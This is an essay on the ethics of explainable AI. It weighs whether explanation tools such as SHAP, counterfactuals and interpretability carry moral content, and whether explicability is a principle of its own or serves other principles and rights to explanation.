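# Do explainability tools carry ethical content, or only serve values set elsewhere?

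## What explanation tools do and what "ethical content" could mean

An explanation tool is any technical method that gives people information about why an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced an output or how the system works inside. The field that develops these tools is called explainable AI, or XAI. It developed because banks, employers, hospitals and courts began to rely on predictions from models that even their builders could not understand by reading them.

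Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether explanation tools have any moral character of their own. Some regard them as aids to inspection, useful to anyone who already has a standard from law, ethics or politics. Others think that moral commitments enter a tool during its design and remain when someone else uses it.

### Why an accurate model can be unreadable

A programmer who writes a rule by hand knows what the rule is. The developer of a machine-learning model instead collects past cases with known outcomes, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them, and picks a loss function, a formula that measures how far the model's predictions are from those outcomes. A training program then repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the loss. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, notes that mathematical proof supports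 the equations that guide these adjustments. But the proof concerns error, and nothing in the procedure requires any single weight to match a human idea such as "steady earner". In a large network, each output also depends on a great many weights at once. The developer can therefore test the model on new cases, find it highly accurate, and still be unable to explain an unfavorable result to the person who received it.

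High accuracy can also hide a fault, because a model may get the right answer from an accidental cue. Alpsancar, Matzner and Philippi (2024), in *Unpacking the Purposes of Explainable AI*, list these "Clever-Hans effects" among the known problems. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture. Machine-learning experts built the first explanation techniques for one another, partly to catch such faults in an image-recognition contest.

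### The main kinds of tool, and a refused loan

An invented example makes the tools easier to compare. A bank scores loan applicants by adding their annual income, in units of €10,000, to their years in the current job, and it lends to anyone whose total is at least 10. One applicant earns €30,000 and has two years in the job, written (3, 2), so the total is 5 and the bank refuses the loan. The average across all applicants is (4, 4), a total of 8, and the average among those who just pass is (7, 3), a total of exactly 10. The formula is simple enough to understand without a tool, so anyone can check what a tool reports against it.

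The bank's formula is a model that people can read directly. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a model "glass-box" when its designers specify the decision logic openly and keep it small enough for a person to take in. A glass-box model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer such models wherever they are feasible, but researchers know of no readable design for large language models and many other modern systems. For those, people rely on post hoc explanations, which a tool computes after the fact.

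Feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. The refused applicant scores 3 points below the average applicant, and an attribution could assign 1 of those points to income and 2 to years in the job. When a model is too complex to read, the tool has to estimate these numbers. One way is to mask or alter inputs and record how the output changes. The tool LIME instead fits a simple linear formula to the model's behaviour near a single case. SHAP, also widely used, applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. For images, the numbers usually appear as a heat map over the picture. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and 70.6% had used feature attribution, in 16 different versions.

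A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. The refused applicant is 5 points short. The applicant would have had enough points with an income of €80,000 and the same two years in the job, with the same income and seven years in the job, or with an income of €50,000 and five years in the job. All three statements are true, but a letter to the applicant will probably include only one or two. None of them establishes whether the applicant has recourse, which is the practical ability to get a different decision by changing something.

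Methods that inspect a network's internal activity, often called mechanistic interpretability, look for patterns that match a recognisable concept in the numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers then remove or alter a component to see whether the output changes. One such method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activity of the first as a combination of a few simpler elements, which people then try to label. If the bank replaced its formula with a neural network, a researcher might find a component that becomes active for applicants with unstable employment, and could test whether the refusals depend on it. This work requires full access to the model. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) therefore matches it to developers, and matches counterfactuals to the people who make decisions with a model, check it or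 are affected by the result.

All the post hoc methods share a limit. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that we can give a decision-maker's reasons only if it has recognisable concerns and beliefs and we can answer normative questions about it. Opaque models do not meet these conditions, so a tool's output is better read as a causal explanation. In the loan case, an attribution can show that a short time in the job lowered the score. It does not show why one year of employment should count for as much as €10,000 of income or why the bar should stand at 10, both of which the bank chose.

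### Two views of the tools

The instrumental view is that explanation tools only help people check or pursue values set elsewhere. Alpsancar, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation needs and ethical demands*, defend its central claim that explainability is "a means to certain ends" and has no value in itself. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) applies this view to government, treating explanation as one instrument of accountability alongside audits, impact assessments and changes to liability law. People want different things from the tools. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, more than half the respondents named debugging as a goal, more than half named trust, and 8.8% mentioned compliance with regulations.

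Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give the idea a mathematical form. They start from a decision problem, which has a set of available actions, the possible states of the world with their probabilities, and a utility function that scores each action in each state. The value of an explanation is how much it improves the expected score. Their example is a doctor who must decide whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, and doing nothing scores ε, a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the probability of disease is *p*, the expected score of a biopsy is also *p*, so the doctor should perform one when *p* is greater than ε. Choosing ε means deciding how likely the disease must be to justify an invasive procedure. This is partly a moral judgement, and somebody has to make it before the explanation is given.

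Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner, who has all the inputs and knows how they relate to the true state, gains nothing from an explanation. The tool computes the explanation from the inputs and the prediction, so the explanation contains no information beyond them. Explanations help only because real people cannot extract all the information in the inputs. The framework fits the instrumental view closely but cannot prove it, because it takes the utility function as given. If an explanation changed what the doctor cares about, the framework could not represent that change.

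Defenders of the value-laden view hold that explanation tools contain or favour moral values through their design. Dhar and colleagues argue that explanation is "not a value-neutral activity", because it involves deciding whose understanding matters and who is accountable for what. They imagine a hospital that predicts which heart-failure patients will return within 30 days. The designers pick the clinician as the user, SHAP as the method and a ranked bar chart as the format. Each choice is sensible, but together they leave out the patient. The chart may also present "prior hospitalisations" as a purely medical factor when, in the data, it partly tracks poverty.

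Morreale, Serrà and Mistufuji (2026) go further in *Emergent, not Immanent*. Drawing on the theorist Karen Barad, they argue that an explanation emerges from the model, data, tool, people and setting together, rather than lying inside the model for a tool to extract. They also argue that every tool reveals some things and hides others. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) likewise finds that methods carry their makers' assumptions about what explanations exist and how people can know them, and warns that these assumptions "are not harmless".

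An assumption about knowledge is not in itself a moral one, so defenders of this argument also need to show whose interests the assumption serves or neglects. SHAP, for example, divides a prediction into shares that add up. Someone can think this describes the model poorly without thinking it is unjust to anyone.

Kasirzadeh gives an example that seems to show that explainability tools carry ethical content. Nora, a competent job candidate, is rejected by a hiring model because she is a woman. That explanation may be true and easy to understand, but Nora would still be right not to accept it as a good one. Kasirzadeh concludes that people have to judge explanations by ethical and social values as well as by accuracy. A defender of the instrumental view can accept all of this and still argue that the tool only revealed a fault in the hiring model, and that the standard for calling it a fault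 came from law and ethics. The example therefore doesn't settle the disagreement.

### Final and instrumental value

The term "instrumental" comes from value theory, the part of philosophy that studies what makes things good. The University of Hong Kong's teaching page *Intrinsic values* defines instrumental value as the value a thing has as a means to some end. A banknote, for example, is worth having for what it buys. Final value is the value a thing has for its own sake. Most people value an evening with friends in this way. A thing can have both kinds of value, as good health does.

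Many writers say "intrinsic" when they mean "final". Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen distinguish the two in *A Distinction in Value*. A thing's intrinsic value depends on its internal properties, whereas a thing has final value if it is valuable as an end. A letter from a dead grandparent may be precious for its own sake because of who wrote it, which is not a property of the paper and ink.

Explainability could have only instrumental value and still not be neutral. Ordinary scissors have only instrumental value, yet they suit right-handed people better than left-handed ones. An explanation tool could likewise serve some people's ends better than others'. Anyone who wants to show that the tools are neutral has to argue for that separately.

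### Four separate questions

The phrase "ethical content" covers at least four different claims, and the loan case shows how they come apart.

- **Duty:** does explainability ground a moral duty? The bank may owe the applicant an explanation as such, or only because fairness or the law already demands one.
- **Building:** does building a tool require moral choices? Somebody has to decide whether to compare the applicant with (4, 4) or with (7, 3), and that decision may be moral or merely technical.
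- **Favouring:** does the finished tool favour some values in ordinary use? Its letters might tend to serve the bank over the applicant, or the reverse, whoever sends them.
- **Effects:** does using the tool have morally important effects? The applicant might appeal, change jobs or give up because of the letter.

A defender of the instrumental view can answer yes to the question about effects and no to the rest. Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* describes this position, though it rejects the neutrality of technology. On that view, a knife can kill one person or peel an orange for another who is starving, and only the uses have moral value. The same argument can be made about an explanation letter, which can help an applicant find an error in the file or help a bank talk someone out of a justified complaint.

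The defender traces the bank's duty back to fairness and adds that the bank could offer an audit instead if that protected applicants better. Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, by contrast, build their framework for explainable AI on moral duties. As for how the tool is built, the defender says that the choice of comparison becomes technical once somebody has said what they want to know. Comparing an applicant with (4, 4) shows how they differ from other applicants, while comparing them with (7, 3) shows how they differ from those who only just got the loan. The choice between these questions belongs to the bank, the applicant or a regulator. As for whom the tool favours, the defender expects the benefit to go to whoever holds it.

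These answers are consistent with one another, which affects how to read the evidence. An experiment in which explanations lead people into bad decisions shows an effect. To show favouring as well, the researcher would have to find that the effect runs the same way across different users and purposes, and trace it to the design. Evidence about how a tool was built has a similar limit. A developer may think hard about the fairest comparison and then ship the tool with a switch that lets each user choose. Another may copy a default setting without thought, and that default may work against applicants for years. A duty to explain would not make the tools used to fulfil it partial either.

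The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, revised by Franssen, van de Poel and colleagues in July 2026, describes the view that technology is value-laden as probably the majority position. It also warns that talk of technologies as moral agents can run together the ideas that technologies carry values, that they shape what people do, and that they are agents. The entry lists "explainability" among the newer concepts that are clearly normative. This classification applies to the concept, which expresses a demand that people make of AI systems, and leaves open whether a program such as SHAP has any moral content.

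Philosophical argument can settle whether a duty to explain stands on its own and what it would take for a tool to contain a value. The mathematics of the methods can show where a builder has to choose, but not whether the choice is a moral one. Experiments can establish effects on the people they test. Reviews and interviews can show which choices builders make and for whom, and legal texts can show which duties lawmakers have already fixed. Practice inside AI laboratories can show whether the same answers hold when an explanation's reader is the model's own developer.

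## Is explainability a moral principle or a means to other principles?

Philosophers have argued about the duty to explain AI mostly in terms that come from medical ethics. In 1979 Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles for doctors and medical researchers, an approach ethicists call principlism. Beneficence is the duty to do good, and non-maleficence is the duty not to cause harm. Respect for autonomy protects people's right to decide about their own treatment, and justice concerns the fair distribution of benefits, risks and costs. None of these principles is absolute, so doctors have to weigh them against each other. A surgeon, for example, injures a patient for the sake of a greater good.

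### Why Floridi and colleagues added a fifth principle

By 2018 companies, governments and charities had published many lists of principles for AI. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, warned of a "market for principles", in which organisations would choose the list that suited them. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, had already tried to merge the lists into one. They compared 47 principles from six documents, including the Asilomar principles of January 2017 and a House of Lords report of April 2018. The four principles of bioethics covered much of this material. For example, five of the six documents listed privacy as a principle, which Floridi and colleagues placed under non-maleficence.

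The four principles did not cover a demand that appeared in all six documents, under names such as "transparency", "intelligibility" and "accountability". The organisations wanted people to be able to understand how AI systems reach decisions and to hold someone accountable for those decisions. Floridi and colleagues connect this demand to a difference between AI and medicine. In a hospital, it is usually clear who is a doctor and who is a patient, but the same person may apply AI to others in one setting and be subject to it in another. A small fraction of humanity also designs AI systems that affect almost everyone else.

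They called the missing principle explicability and divided it into intelligibility, which answers "how does it work?", and accountability, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?"

Floridi and colleagues describe explicability as "enabling" the other four principles. People cannot tell whether a system does good or harm unless they understand what it is doing. They also need to know how a machine would act in their place before they can sensibly decide whether to hand a decision over to it. They need some idea of why a bad outcome happened to hold an organisation to account for it. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI adopted explicability as one of its own four principles, alongside respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm and fairness.

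The comparison of six documents shows that the demand for explainability was widespread. The organisations behind them may have agreed on explainability only as a means to other principles, so their agreement doesn't show that it is a basic moral principle. Floridi and Cowls also acknowledge that all six documents came from global initiatives or Western liberal democracies.

### What a tool can contribute to explicability

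The two halves of explicability, intelligibility and accountability, call for different measures. Floridi and colleagues recommended making decisions intelligible by letting people obtain "a factual, direct, and clear explanation" of them. For accountability they proposed mostly institutions: courts that can examine algorithmic decisions, auditors, an "AI ombudsperson", a complaints process and liability insurance. They suggested zero-knowledge proofs where disclosure would be too dangerous. These are cryptographic methods that let one party show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A bank might use such a proof to show a court that its model takes no account of an applicant's sex, while keeping the model secret. The bank would then be somewhat accountable, but the applicant would still understand very little about how it made the decision.

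Explanation tools mainly serve intelligibility. In the earlier loan example, a feature attribution can show the refused applicant how much a short time in the job lowered the score, but it does not identify the manager who has to answer for the refusal. Floridi and colleagues divide explicability into intelligibility, which they call "epistemological", meaning that it concerns knowledge, and accountability, which they call ethical. Someone can therefore accept explicability as a full moral principle and still hold the instrumental view of the tools.

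Critics of the fifth principle often attack only intelligibility, arguing, for instance, that an opaque system is acceptable if it is accurate enough. That argument does not undermine accountability, because a hospital can compensate patients and answer in court for a system that nobody on its staff understands.

### The argument that four principles are enough

Some ethicists agree that explicability matters but deny that it is a fifth principle. Their position is reductionist because they reduce the demand for explicability to existing ethical principles.

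1. A moral principle states a final end, something to pursue for its own sake, and other moral standards draw their support from it.
2. People want AI systems to be explicable only for the sake of other principles, such as avoiding harm or treating people fairly.
3. Explicability is therefore not a principle. It is either knowledge that people need in order to follow a principle, or a demand that they derive from one.

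Justice, for example, requires at least that we treat equals equally, a rule philosophers traditionally credit to Aristotle. A bank cannot check whether it has treated two similar applicants equally without some idea of what its model responds to. The bank needs that knowledge to follow the rule, so no second rule is needed to require it.

A derived demand arises when someone applies a principle to a particular case. Doctors who respect autonomy ask for informed consent before they treat a patient. If a doctor relies on an AI system for the diagnosis, informed consent may require an explanation of the system's result.

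Reductionists also argue that the best apparent evidence for a fifth principle, cases where explicability seems to conflict with one of the other four, really shows conflicts among those four. Suppose a hospital must choose between an accurate model that nobody can read and a less accurate one that doctors can follow. The choice seems to set beneficence against explicability. But the hospital presumably wants the readable model for some further reason, such as catching dangerous errors (non-maleficence) or checking for bias (justice). The real conflict is between beneficence and one of those principles, so weighing explicability as well would count the same concern twice. Where no other principle is at stake, as perhaps with a program that times traffic lights, the lack of an explanation seems a weak reason to give up a useful system.

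Ursin and two colleagues (2021) tested the idea on radiology, one of the medical specialties where AI was most advanced. They searched a medical database for radiological associations' statements on AI and kept seven of the 97 results, all white papers from 2018 to 2020. All seven called for some form of explicability because AI systems are opaque. The associations wanted to prevent errors, justify diagnoses and keep patients' trust. The French radiologists held that a doctor who cannot explain an algorithm's result to the patient must not use the algorithm, even for a second opinion. None of the seven referred to the five-principle framework.

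Ursin and his co-authors conclude that the four principles already cover these reasons. They add that every new principle may dilute the others. Ethicists have already proposed seven principles for public health and sixteen for AI in nuclear medicine.

Seven papers from one specialty show how professional bodies argue, but they are weaker evidence that no other reason for explicability exists. Ursin and his co-authors describe one. Patients may care that doctors followed the correct procedure, whatever the outcome, and may want to understand their condition even when nobody can treat it. The three ethicists say explicability has "intrinsic value" in such cases, which they assign to justice and respect for autonomy.

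This makes the second step of the argument too strong. A patient who wants to understand an untreatable illness may not be using the explanation to get anything else. The reductionist can instead make the weaker claim that every moral reason for explicability belongs under one of the four principles. That is enough to reject a fifth principle, but it doesn't show that explicability is only a means. Whether doctors or banks owe people an explanation for its own sake needs a separate argument.

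### Can a principle sit between theory and practice?

Defenders of the fifth principle reject the first step, that a principle must state a final end. In the early versions of principlism, the four principles were a way around disagreements between moral theories. A utilitarian thinks an act is right if it produces the most well-being, and a Kantian thinks people must never treat others merely as means. They disagree about why a doctor should not deceive a patient, but both can accept respect for autonomy. On this reading, a principle belongs at a middle level, where rival theories can all roughly agree to it and it is still specific enough to help a doctor decide what to do.

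Explicability could qualify on those terms. Under most moral theories, it would be wrong for a professional to rely on a tool while knowing that nobody can understand it. There is also a precedent for a principle that supports the others. In 2005 the philosopher Joseph DeMarco proposed a "mutuality principle", under which people should arrange matters so that basic moral values strengthen one another instead of conflicting. His principle is about the other four principles, and he argued that it does not follow from them.

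A hypothetical example, based on a real model that Rich Caruana and colleagues re-examined in 2015, illustrates the proposal. A doctor has to decide which pneumonia patients to admit and which to treat as outpatients. A colleague offers a model that predicts each patient's risk of dying. The model has learned that patients with asthma are at lower risk, because they died less often in its training data. But they died less often only because their hospitals had sent them to intensive care for more aggressive treatment. A doctor who relied on the model would send home some of the patients who most needed to be admitted.

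Anyone who knows about asthma could spot this fault and have the model retrained. Faults that nobody has spotted are a greater worry. A doctor who uses the model knowing it may have such faults seems to act irresponsibly, even if every patient recovers. Defenders of explicability argue that a list of the foreseeable outcomes for asthma patients does not capture what is wrong with the doctor's conduct.

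The four principles can account for this case, however. For Beauchamp and Childress, non-maleficence includes a duty not to impose risks of harm as well as a duty not to cause it. The doctor breaches the duty about risk on the first day of using the model, whatever happens afterwards. The example shows that understanding a model can be morally urgent, but not that the urgency comes from something other than those four principles.

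A feature attribution could help by showing that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk, but only someone with medical knowledge would recognise this as a mistake.

Another objection to the fifth principle is that doctors are opaque too. They often rely on intuition and cannot fully say how they reached a judgement, so much of ordinary medicine would seem to violate a principle of explicability. Defenders reply that other people can often explain a doctor's decision from the doctor's training, the norms of the profession and the habits of the hospital. An AI model has no comparable social background to examine. This is a reasonable ground for holding models to a stricter standard than doctors, but it means that explicability applies to only one kind of technology, whereas the other four principles apply to scalpels, drugs and software alike. Such a narrow rule looks more like an application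 of the general principles than an addition to them.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "principle". Explicability plausibly counts as a principle if the word means any mid-level rule that rival theories can accept, but probably not if it means a basic standard from which other standards follow. Beauchamp favoured the second usage in 1995, when he wrote that he and Childress meant "the most general normative standards of conduct".

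### Robbins's objection and his catch

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that the demand for explanations should apply to decisions, not to the systems that make them. He compares AI with his daughter. He expects her to explain herself when she hits her brother, but does not mind if she suddenly starts dancing and cannot say why. It would be absurd to demand that children be "explicable" in everything they do, because only some of their actions can hurt anyone.

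Robbins thinks the same is true of software. Nobody comes to harm if a program cannot explain its moves in the board game Go. He also describes an algorithm that analyses the sound of emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and detected the condition about 30 seconds sooner on average. A rule that all AI must be explicable would prevent emergency services from using it. Robbins would judge such an algorithm by its accuracy rather than its reasons.

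But people need to know something about a system before they can call it low-risk. Robbins says that the emergency algorithm cannot cause harm, but he mentions in a footnote that operators might stop suspecting a heart attack whenever the algorithm doesn't flag one. He also discusses a program that identifies cancerous moles better than dermatologists do but performs poorly on dark skin. He considers this a problem of accuracy, not explanation. Tests on patients with different skin colours would reveal this moral fault without any explanation tool, which supports the instrumental view.

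For high-risk decisions, Robbins describes a catch-22. Suppose a lending model's explanation for a refusal is that the applicant is short and lives in a mostly dark-skinned neighbourhood, and its explanation for an approval is low debt relative to savings and high income relative to rent. These explanations are useful only if the loan officer already knows which reasons are acceptable. But a bank that already knows this doesn't need machine learning, because it could write the acceptable reasons into an ordinary program that anyone with access to the code could read. Robbins concludes that opaque models should not make decisions that require an explanation.

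The catch depends on conflating knowledge of which reasons are acceptable with knowledge of the whole rule. A loan officer can know that savings matter and height doesn't without knowing how much savings should count. The invented bank described earlier treated one year in a job as equal to €10,000 of income. A real bank could approve of both inputs and still not know whether that weighting predicts repayment. Banks train models on past loans to find out. The officer can also recognise a bad reason without having a complete list of good ones. Robbins's argument works when people could write the whole rule themselves, but it is much weaker when they know only which reasons to exclude.

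Robbins accepts that an explanation can also suggest a reason that nobody had thought of. If a diagnostic model relied on a particular eye colour, researchers could test whether that colour indicates the disease. He regards this as a gain in knowledge rather than a moral reason to require explanations.

Robbins's objections concern intelligibility. He argues that explicability is meant to let a human accept, disregard, challenge or overrule an algorithm's decisions, so the explanation should go to the person using the system rather than the person it affects. His objections leave open who is accountable when, for example, an applicant is refused.

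### A means to which ends?

In *Unpacking the Purposes of Explainable AI*, Alpsancar and colleagues agree with Robbins that explainability has no value in itself and that some AI systems do not need it. But they do not think he solves the problem by sorting decisions instead of systems, because whether a decision needs an explanation depends on the setting, including who is asking and what they want to do with the answer. They therefore treat explainability as a disposition of a whole arrangement of people and technology. This disposition becomes real only when people use it to explain things to one another.

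Anyone who calls explainability a means has to say what purpose it serves. Alpsancar and colleagues sort the usual answers into three groups. Functional purposes include finding faults in a system and improving it. Social or economic purposes include satisfying customers, for example by explaining a robot's odd behaviour so that people do not find it creepy. Normative purposes include respecting ethical principles and obeying the law, for example by giving reasons for a refused loan so that the applicant can contest the decision. They also distinguish between when an explanation is ethically obligatory and when it is helpful to a particular person.

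These purposes can conflict within a single letter from a bank. The bank's engineers would want to see every input that affected the score, even those that would embarrass the bank. The customer service department might prefer a short, reassuring letter. An applicant who wants to appeal needs to know the weakest point in the bank's reasoning, which the reassuring letter would probably leave out. If the bank chose its explanation tool by customer satisfaction, it could achieve its commercial purpose while defeating the normative one.

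Matteo Turilli and Luciano Floridi allowed for such conflicts in 2009, when they called transparency a "pro-ethical condition" rather than a principle. In their view, it can either help people act on their principles or impair their efforts to do so. Its effect depends on what people disclose and to whom. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, notes that a full explanation of how a system assessed job applicants might reveal sensitive facts about them, and that a simple model that people can read may rely on inputs that closely track race or gender. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen warns that experts who have to justify themselves to non-experts may start to act only on reasons that non-experts can follow.

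Floridi thus helped to make explicability a principle nine years after he had helped to deny that transparency was one. The two positions are closer than they sound, because explicability includes accountability, which is more than the disclosure of information, and Floridi and colleagues still describe explicability as "a critical tool" for building public trust. But calling explicability "enabling" leaves out the other half of the earlier claim, that transparency can also impair other principles. For example, an explanation impairs non-maleficence when it reassures people about a harmful system.

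### A derived duty can still bind

Even if the reductionists are right, explicability carries moral weight. A driver's duty to look behind the car before reversing comes entirely from the duty not to injure people. But a driver who reverses without looking does something wrong, even if the road turns out to be empty. The doctor who relies on an unexamined pneumonia model is in much the same position.

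Cheon describes explicability as a prima facie duty, which binds unless a weightier consideration overrides it. The four principles of bioethics have the same standing. Cheon limits the duty to morally significant uses of AI, especially assessing a person's abilities or character, as in job interviews and criminal sentencing. Developers, the organisations that commission a system and regulators all share the duty. A hospital might be justified in using an opaque model that diagnoses a disease more accurately, and an emergency service might have no time for detailed explanations. In each case someone has to give a good reason for the exception, and Cheon adds that the people affected have to accept the trade-off.

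Cheon keeps the word "principle" and the reductionists reject it, but in most cases they would give a bank much the same advice. They could disagree about whether something else can replace explanations. Suppose an independent audit would catch more unfair refusals than letters of explanation do. If explicability matters only for the sake of fairness, the bank can replace the letters with the audit without losing anything of moral importance. If it also serves autonomy, the applicant may still have a claim to a letter. If it is a basic principle, the bank has given up something that matters even when fairness and autonomy are both secure.

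A duty to explain that derives from another principle also depends on whether explanations serve that principle. In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen argue that explainability must meet certain conditions to count as a moral requirement, and that it currently often fails to meet them. If a hospital's duty to explain exists to protect patients from errors, the hospital does not fulfil it by buying a tool that doesn't help its doctors find errors.

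## Are people owed explanations whatever the outcome?

Suppose a bank's opaque model refuses a loan to someone who would not have repaid it. Auditors have found that the model makes fewer mistakes than the loan officers did, and that it treats men and women alike. But nobody can tell the applicant why the bank refused. If explanations matter only because they lead to better decisions, the applicant has nothing to complain about.

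Several philosophers think the applicant may still have a complaint. They argue that explanation matters morally even when it doesn't lead to better results, but this doesn't show that it has final value. The applicant might need the explanation for something other than the right result, such as control over their own life.

### Dehumanisation

In *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, Colaner (2022) accepts that explanations help people secure fairness, trust and accountability. He argues that they are also intrinsically valuable, because systems that nobody can explain can be dehumanising. He offers three arguments, from participation, knowledge and actualization, and holds that each succeeds on its own.

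An argument from participation could start from the idea that people take part in a decision by responding to it, for example by correcting a fact or objecting to a standard. An applicant who learns only that the bank has refused them can do neither, so the bank does not treat them as a participant. An argument from knowledge could hold that it is good for people to understand what happens in their own lives, even when they can do nothing about it. An argument from actualization, which usually means developing and using one's capacities, could hold that people have fewer chances to reason and choose when they live under decisions they cannot understand. Aristotle thought reasoning and choosing were central to a good human life.

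In these versions, only the argument from knowledge comes close to giving explanations final value, and even there only the applicant's understanding is worth having for its own sake, while the explanation is a means to it. Participation is more complicated, because a part of something differs from a means to it. Practising scales is a means to playing a sonata well, whereas the slow movement is part of the sonata, or, as philosophers say, helps "constitute" it. If hearing and answering reasons is part of participating in a decision, explanations share in the value of participation more closely than a mere means would.

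The word "intrinsic" also fits awkwardly with the appeal to dehumanisation. If explanations matter because people suffer an indignity without them, then human dignity is the more basic value. Colaner also claims only that unexplainable systems can dehumanise people, and some, such as an unexplainable spam filter, presumably don't.

### Speaking up for oneself

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) argues that people have a right to explanations from powerful institutions. One example involves IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C., introduced to identify weak teachers as part of a school reform that began in 2009. The city used the model's results when deciding whom to fire, but the model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain the results. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues had lost their jobs, asked how anyone could justify evaluating people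 by a measure they could not explain.

Vredenburgh adopts the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's idea that a right is a limit on what decision-makers may do. To justify such a limit, one has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes only tolerable burdens.

The interest in this case is "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to put one's interests to those who make the rules (representation), plan one's behaviour around the rules (agency), and get mistakes and unfairness corrected (accountability). Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, has none of these abilities and goes to his execution without ever learning the charge. Vredenburgh limits the argument to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, whether or not those institutions use computers.

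Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to answer a possible objection that people need only evidence that something has gone wrong, which an audit could provide. Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not have known that the score was grounds for a complaint. They need to know why the employer thinks a test like this is relevant to the job before they can challenge it.

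Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people two kinds of explanation, which most explanation tools do not produce. The first is a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for it. The second is a causal explanation of what generally brings about the result that the rule rewards, such as what helps borrowers repay their loans. This causal explanation is different from tracing how a model reached one decision, and Vredenburgh distinguishes it from proposals to give people counterfactuals about a model's inputs and outputs. The bank in the earlier loan example would have to state its formula and its pass mark, and defend both.

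Institutions could usually meet these demands without giving up complex models. They can describe the rules at a high level, if necessary by building a simpler model with explicit rules that gives much the same outputs. Vredenburgh cites the Australian government's automated search for welfare overpayments, which treated annual income as if it were earned evenly across the year and so sent mistaken debt notices to seasonal workers. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct the mistakes without knowing how the system had processed their own files.

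Many people could not use even a simple explanation on their own, so Vredenburgh also proposes free access to experts, who would work much like welfare caseworkers. The right to explanation completely rules out opaque, high-stakes procedures that impose harms or distribute entitlements while giving people no chance to understand how to follow the rules.

In this argument, explanation has instrumental value. People need explanations to advocate for themselves, and they need to advocate for themselves because powerful institutions would otherwise be unfair and illegitimate. Vredenburgh allows that some institutions should reduce people's need for self-advocacy instead of explaining more. For example, where there are few routes to a good job, creating new ones may help people more than giving them detailed advice about the existing ones. But a right based on an instrumental value can still be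 strict, just as a driver's duty to look before reversing is strict.

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, deny that people have a right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. The claim that explanations are necessary looks like the easiest part of Vredenburgh's argument to attack. An expert with access to the files might, free of charge, find and correct an error that the applicant knew nothing about. This would secure accountability without an explanation to the applicant. Representation and agency are harder to secure this way, because nobody else can decide what the applicant values or plan the applicant's life.

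Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, concentrates on that last point. When opaque algorithms make life-changing decisions, they can stop people from shaping their lives according to their own goals and preferences. An applicant who doesn't know whether the bank refused them for a low income or a short time in their job cannot sensibly choose between looking for a better-paid job and staying in the current one. This is true even if the bank was right to refuse. Explanation is again a means, this time to autonomy, and it helps only people who can still act on it. The argument does not cover the patient mentioned earlier who wants to understand an untreatable illness, though an argument from knowledge like Colaner's might.

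### Power over other people

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks what people who govern owe to those they govern. He defines governing as settling, carrying out and enforcing an institution's rules. A social media company that polices its users' speech therefore governs them, much as a welfare office governs its claimants.

Lazar argues that power over other people is suspect even when the powerful use it well, because it exposes people to wrongful interference, places some above others and takes decisions away from the community. Unless the goal is extremely valuable, those who govern must therefore follow proper procedures and have the authority to govern. Citizens must also be able to find out whether these conditions hold, which Lazar calls the publicity requirement. They can do this only if the powerful can explain their decisions.

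Lazar illustrates the requirement with an imaginary town that wants 100 new litter constables. A computer picks them at random and in secret, notifies only the people chosen and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders a passer-by to pick up litter that someone else dropped. The constable cannot prove the appointment, and Lazar doubts that the passer-by has any reason to obey. The town failed to give the constables authority because it appointed them in secret.

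In another of Lazar's examples, two people make exactly the same choices and do very well. One makes every decision by horoscope and is lucky, while the other understands why the choices are right. Lazar thinks the first person is less self-determining, and that the same is true of a community that relies on models nobody understands.

The powerful owe these explanations mainly to the political community. If a welfare office correctly refuses a claim, the claimant may have no personal complaint, but other citizens do if they cannot tell whether the office acted legitimately. Officials do not have to volunteer an explanation for every decision, as long as they can give one when the community asks. Where a public explanation would let people game the system or help an enemy, officials can explain the decision to elected representatives in private.

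Lazar connects explanation more closely to final value than Vredenburgh or Vaassen does. In his view, successful democratic institutions are themselves relations of equality and collective self-determination, rather than a means to them. Explanations are necessary for democracy to have this non-instrumental value, but they aren't good for their own sake. A government that explained everything and ignored every complaint would give its citizens very little self-determination.

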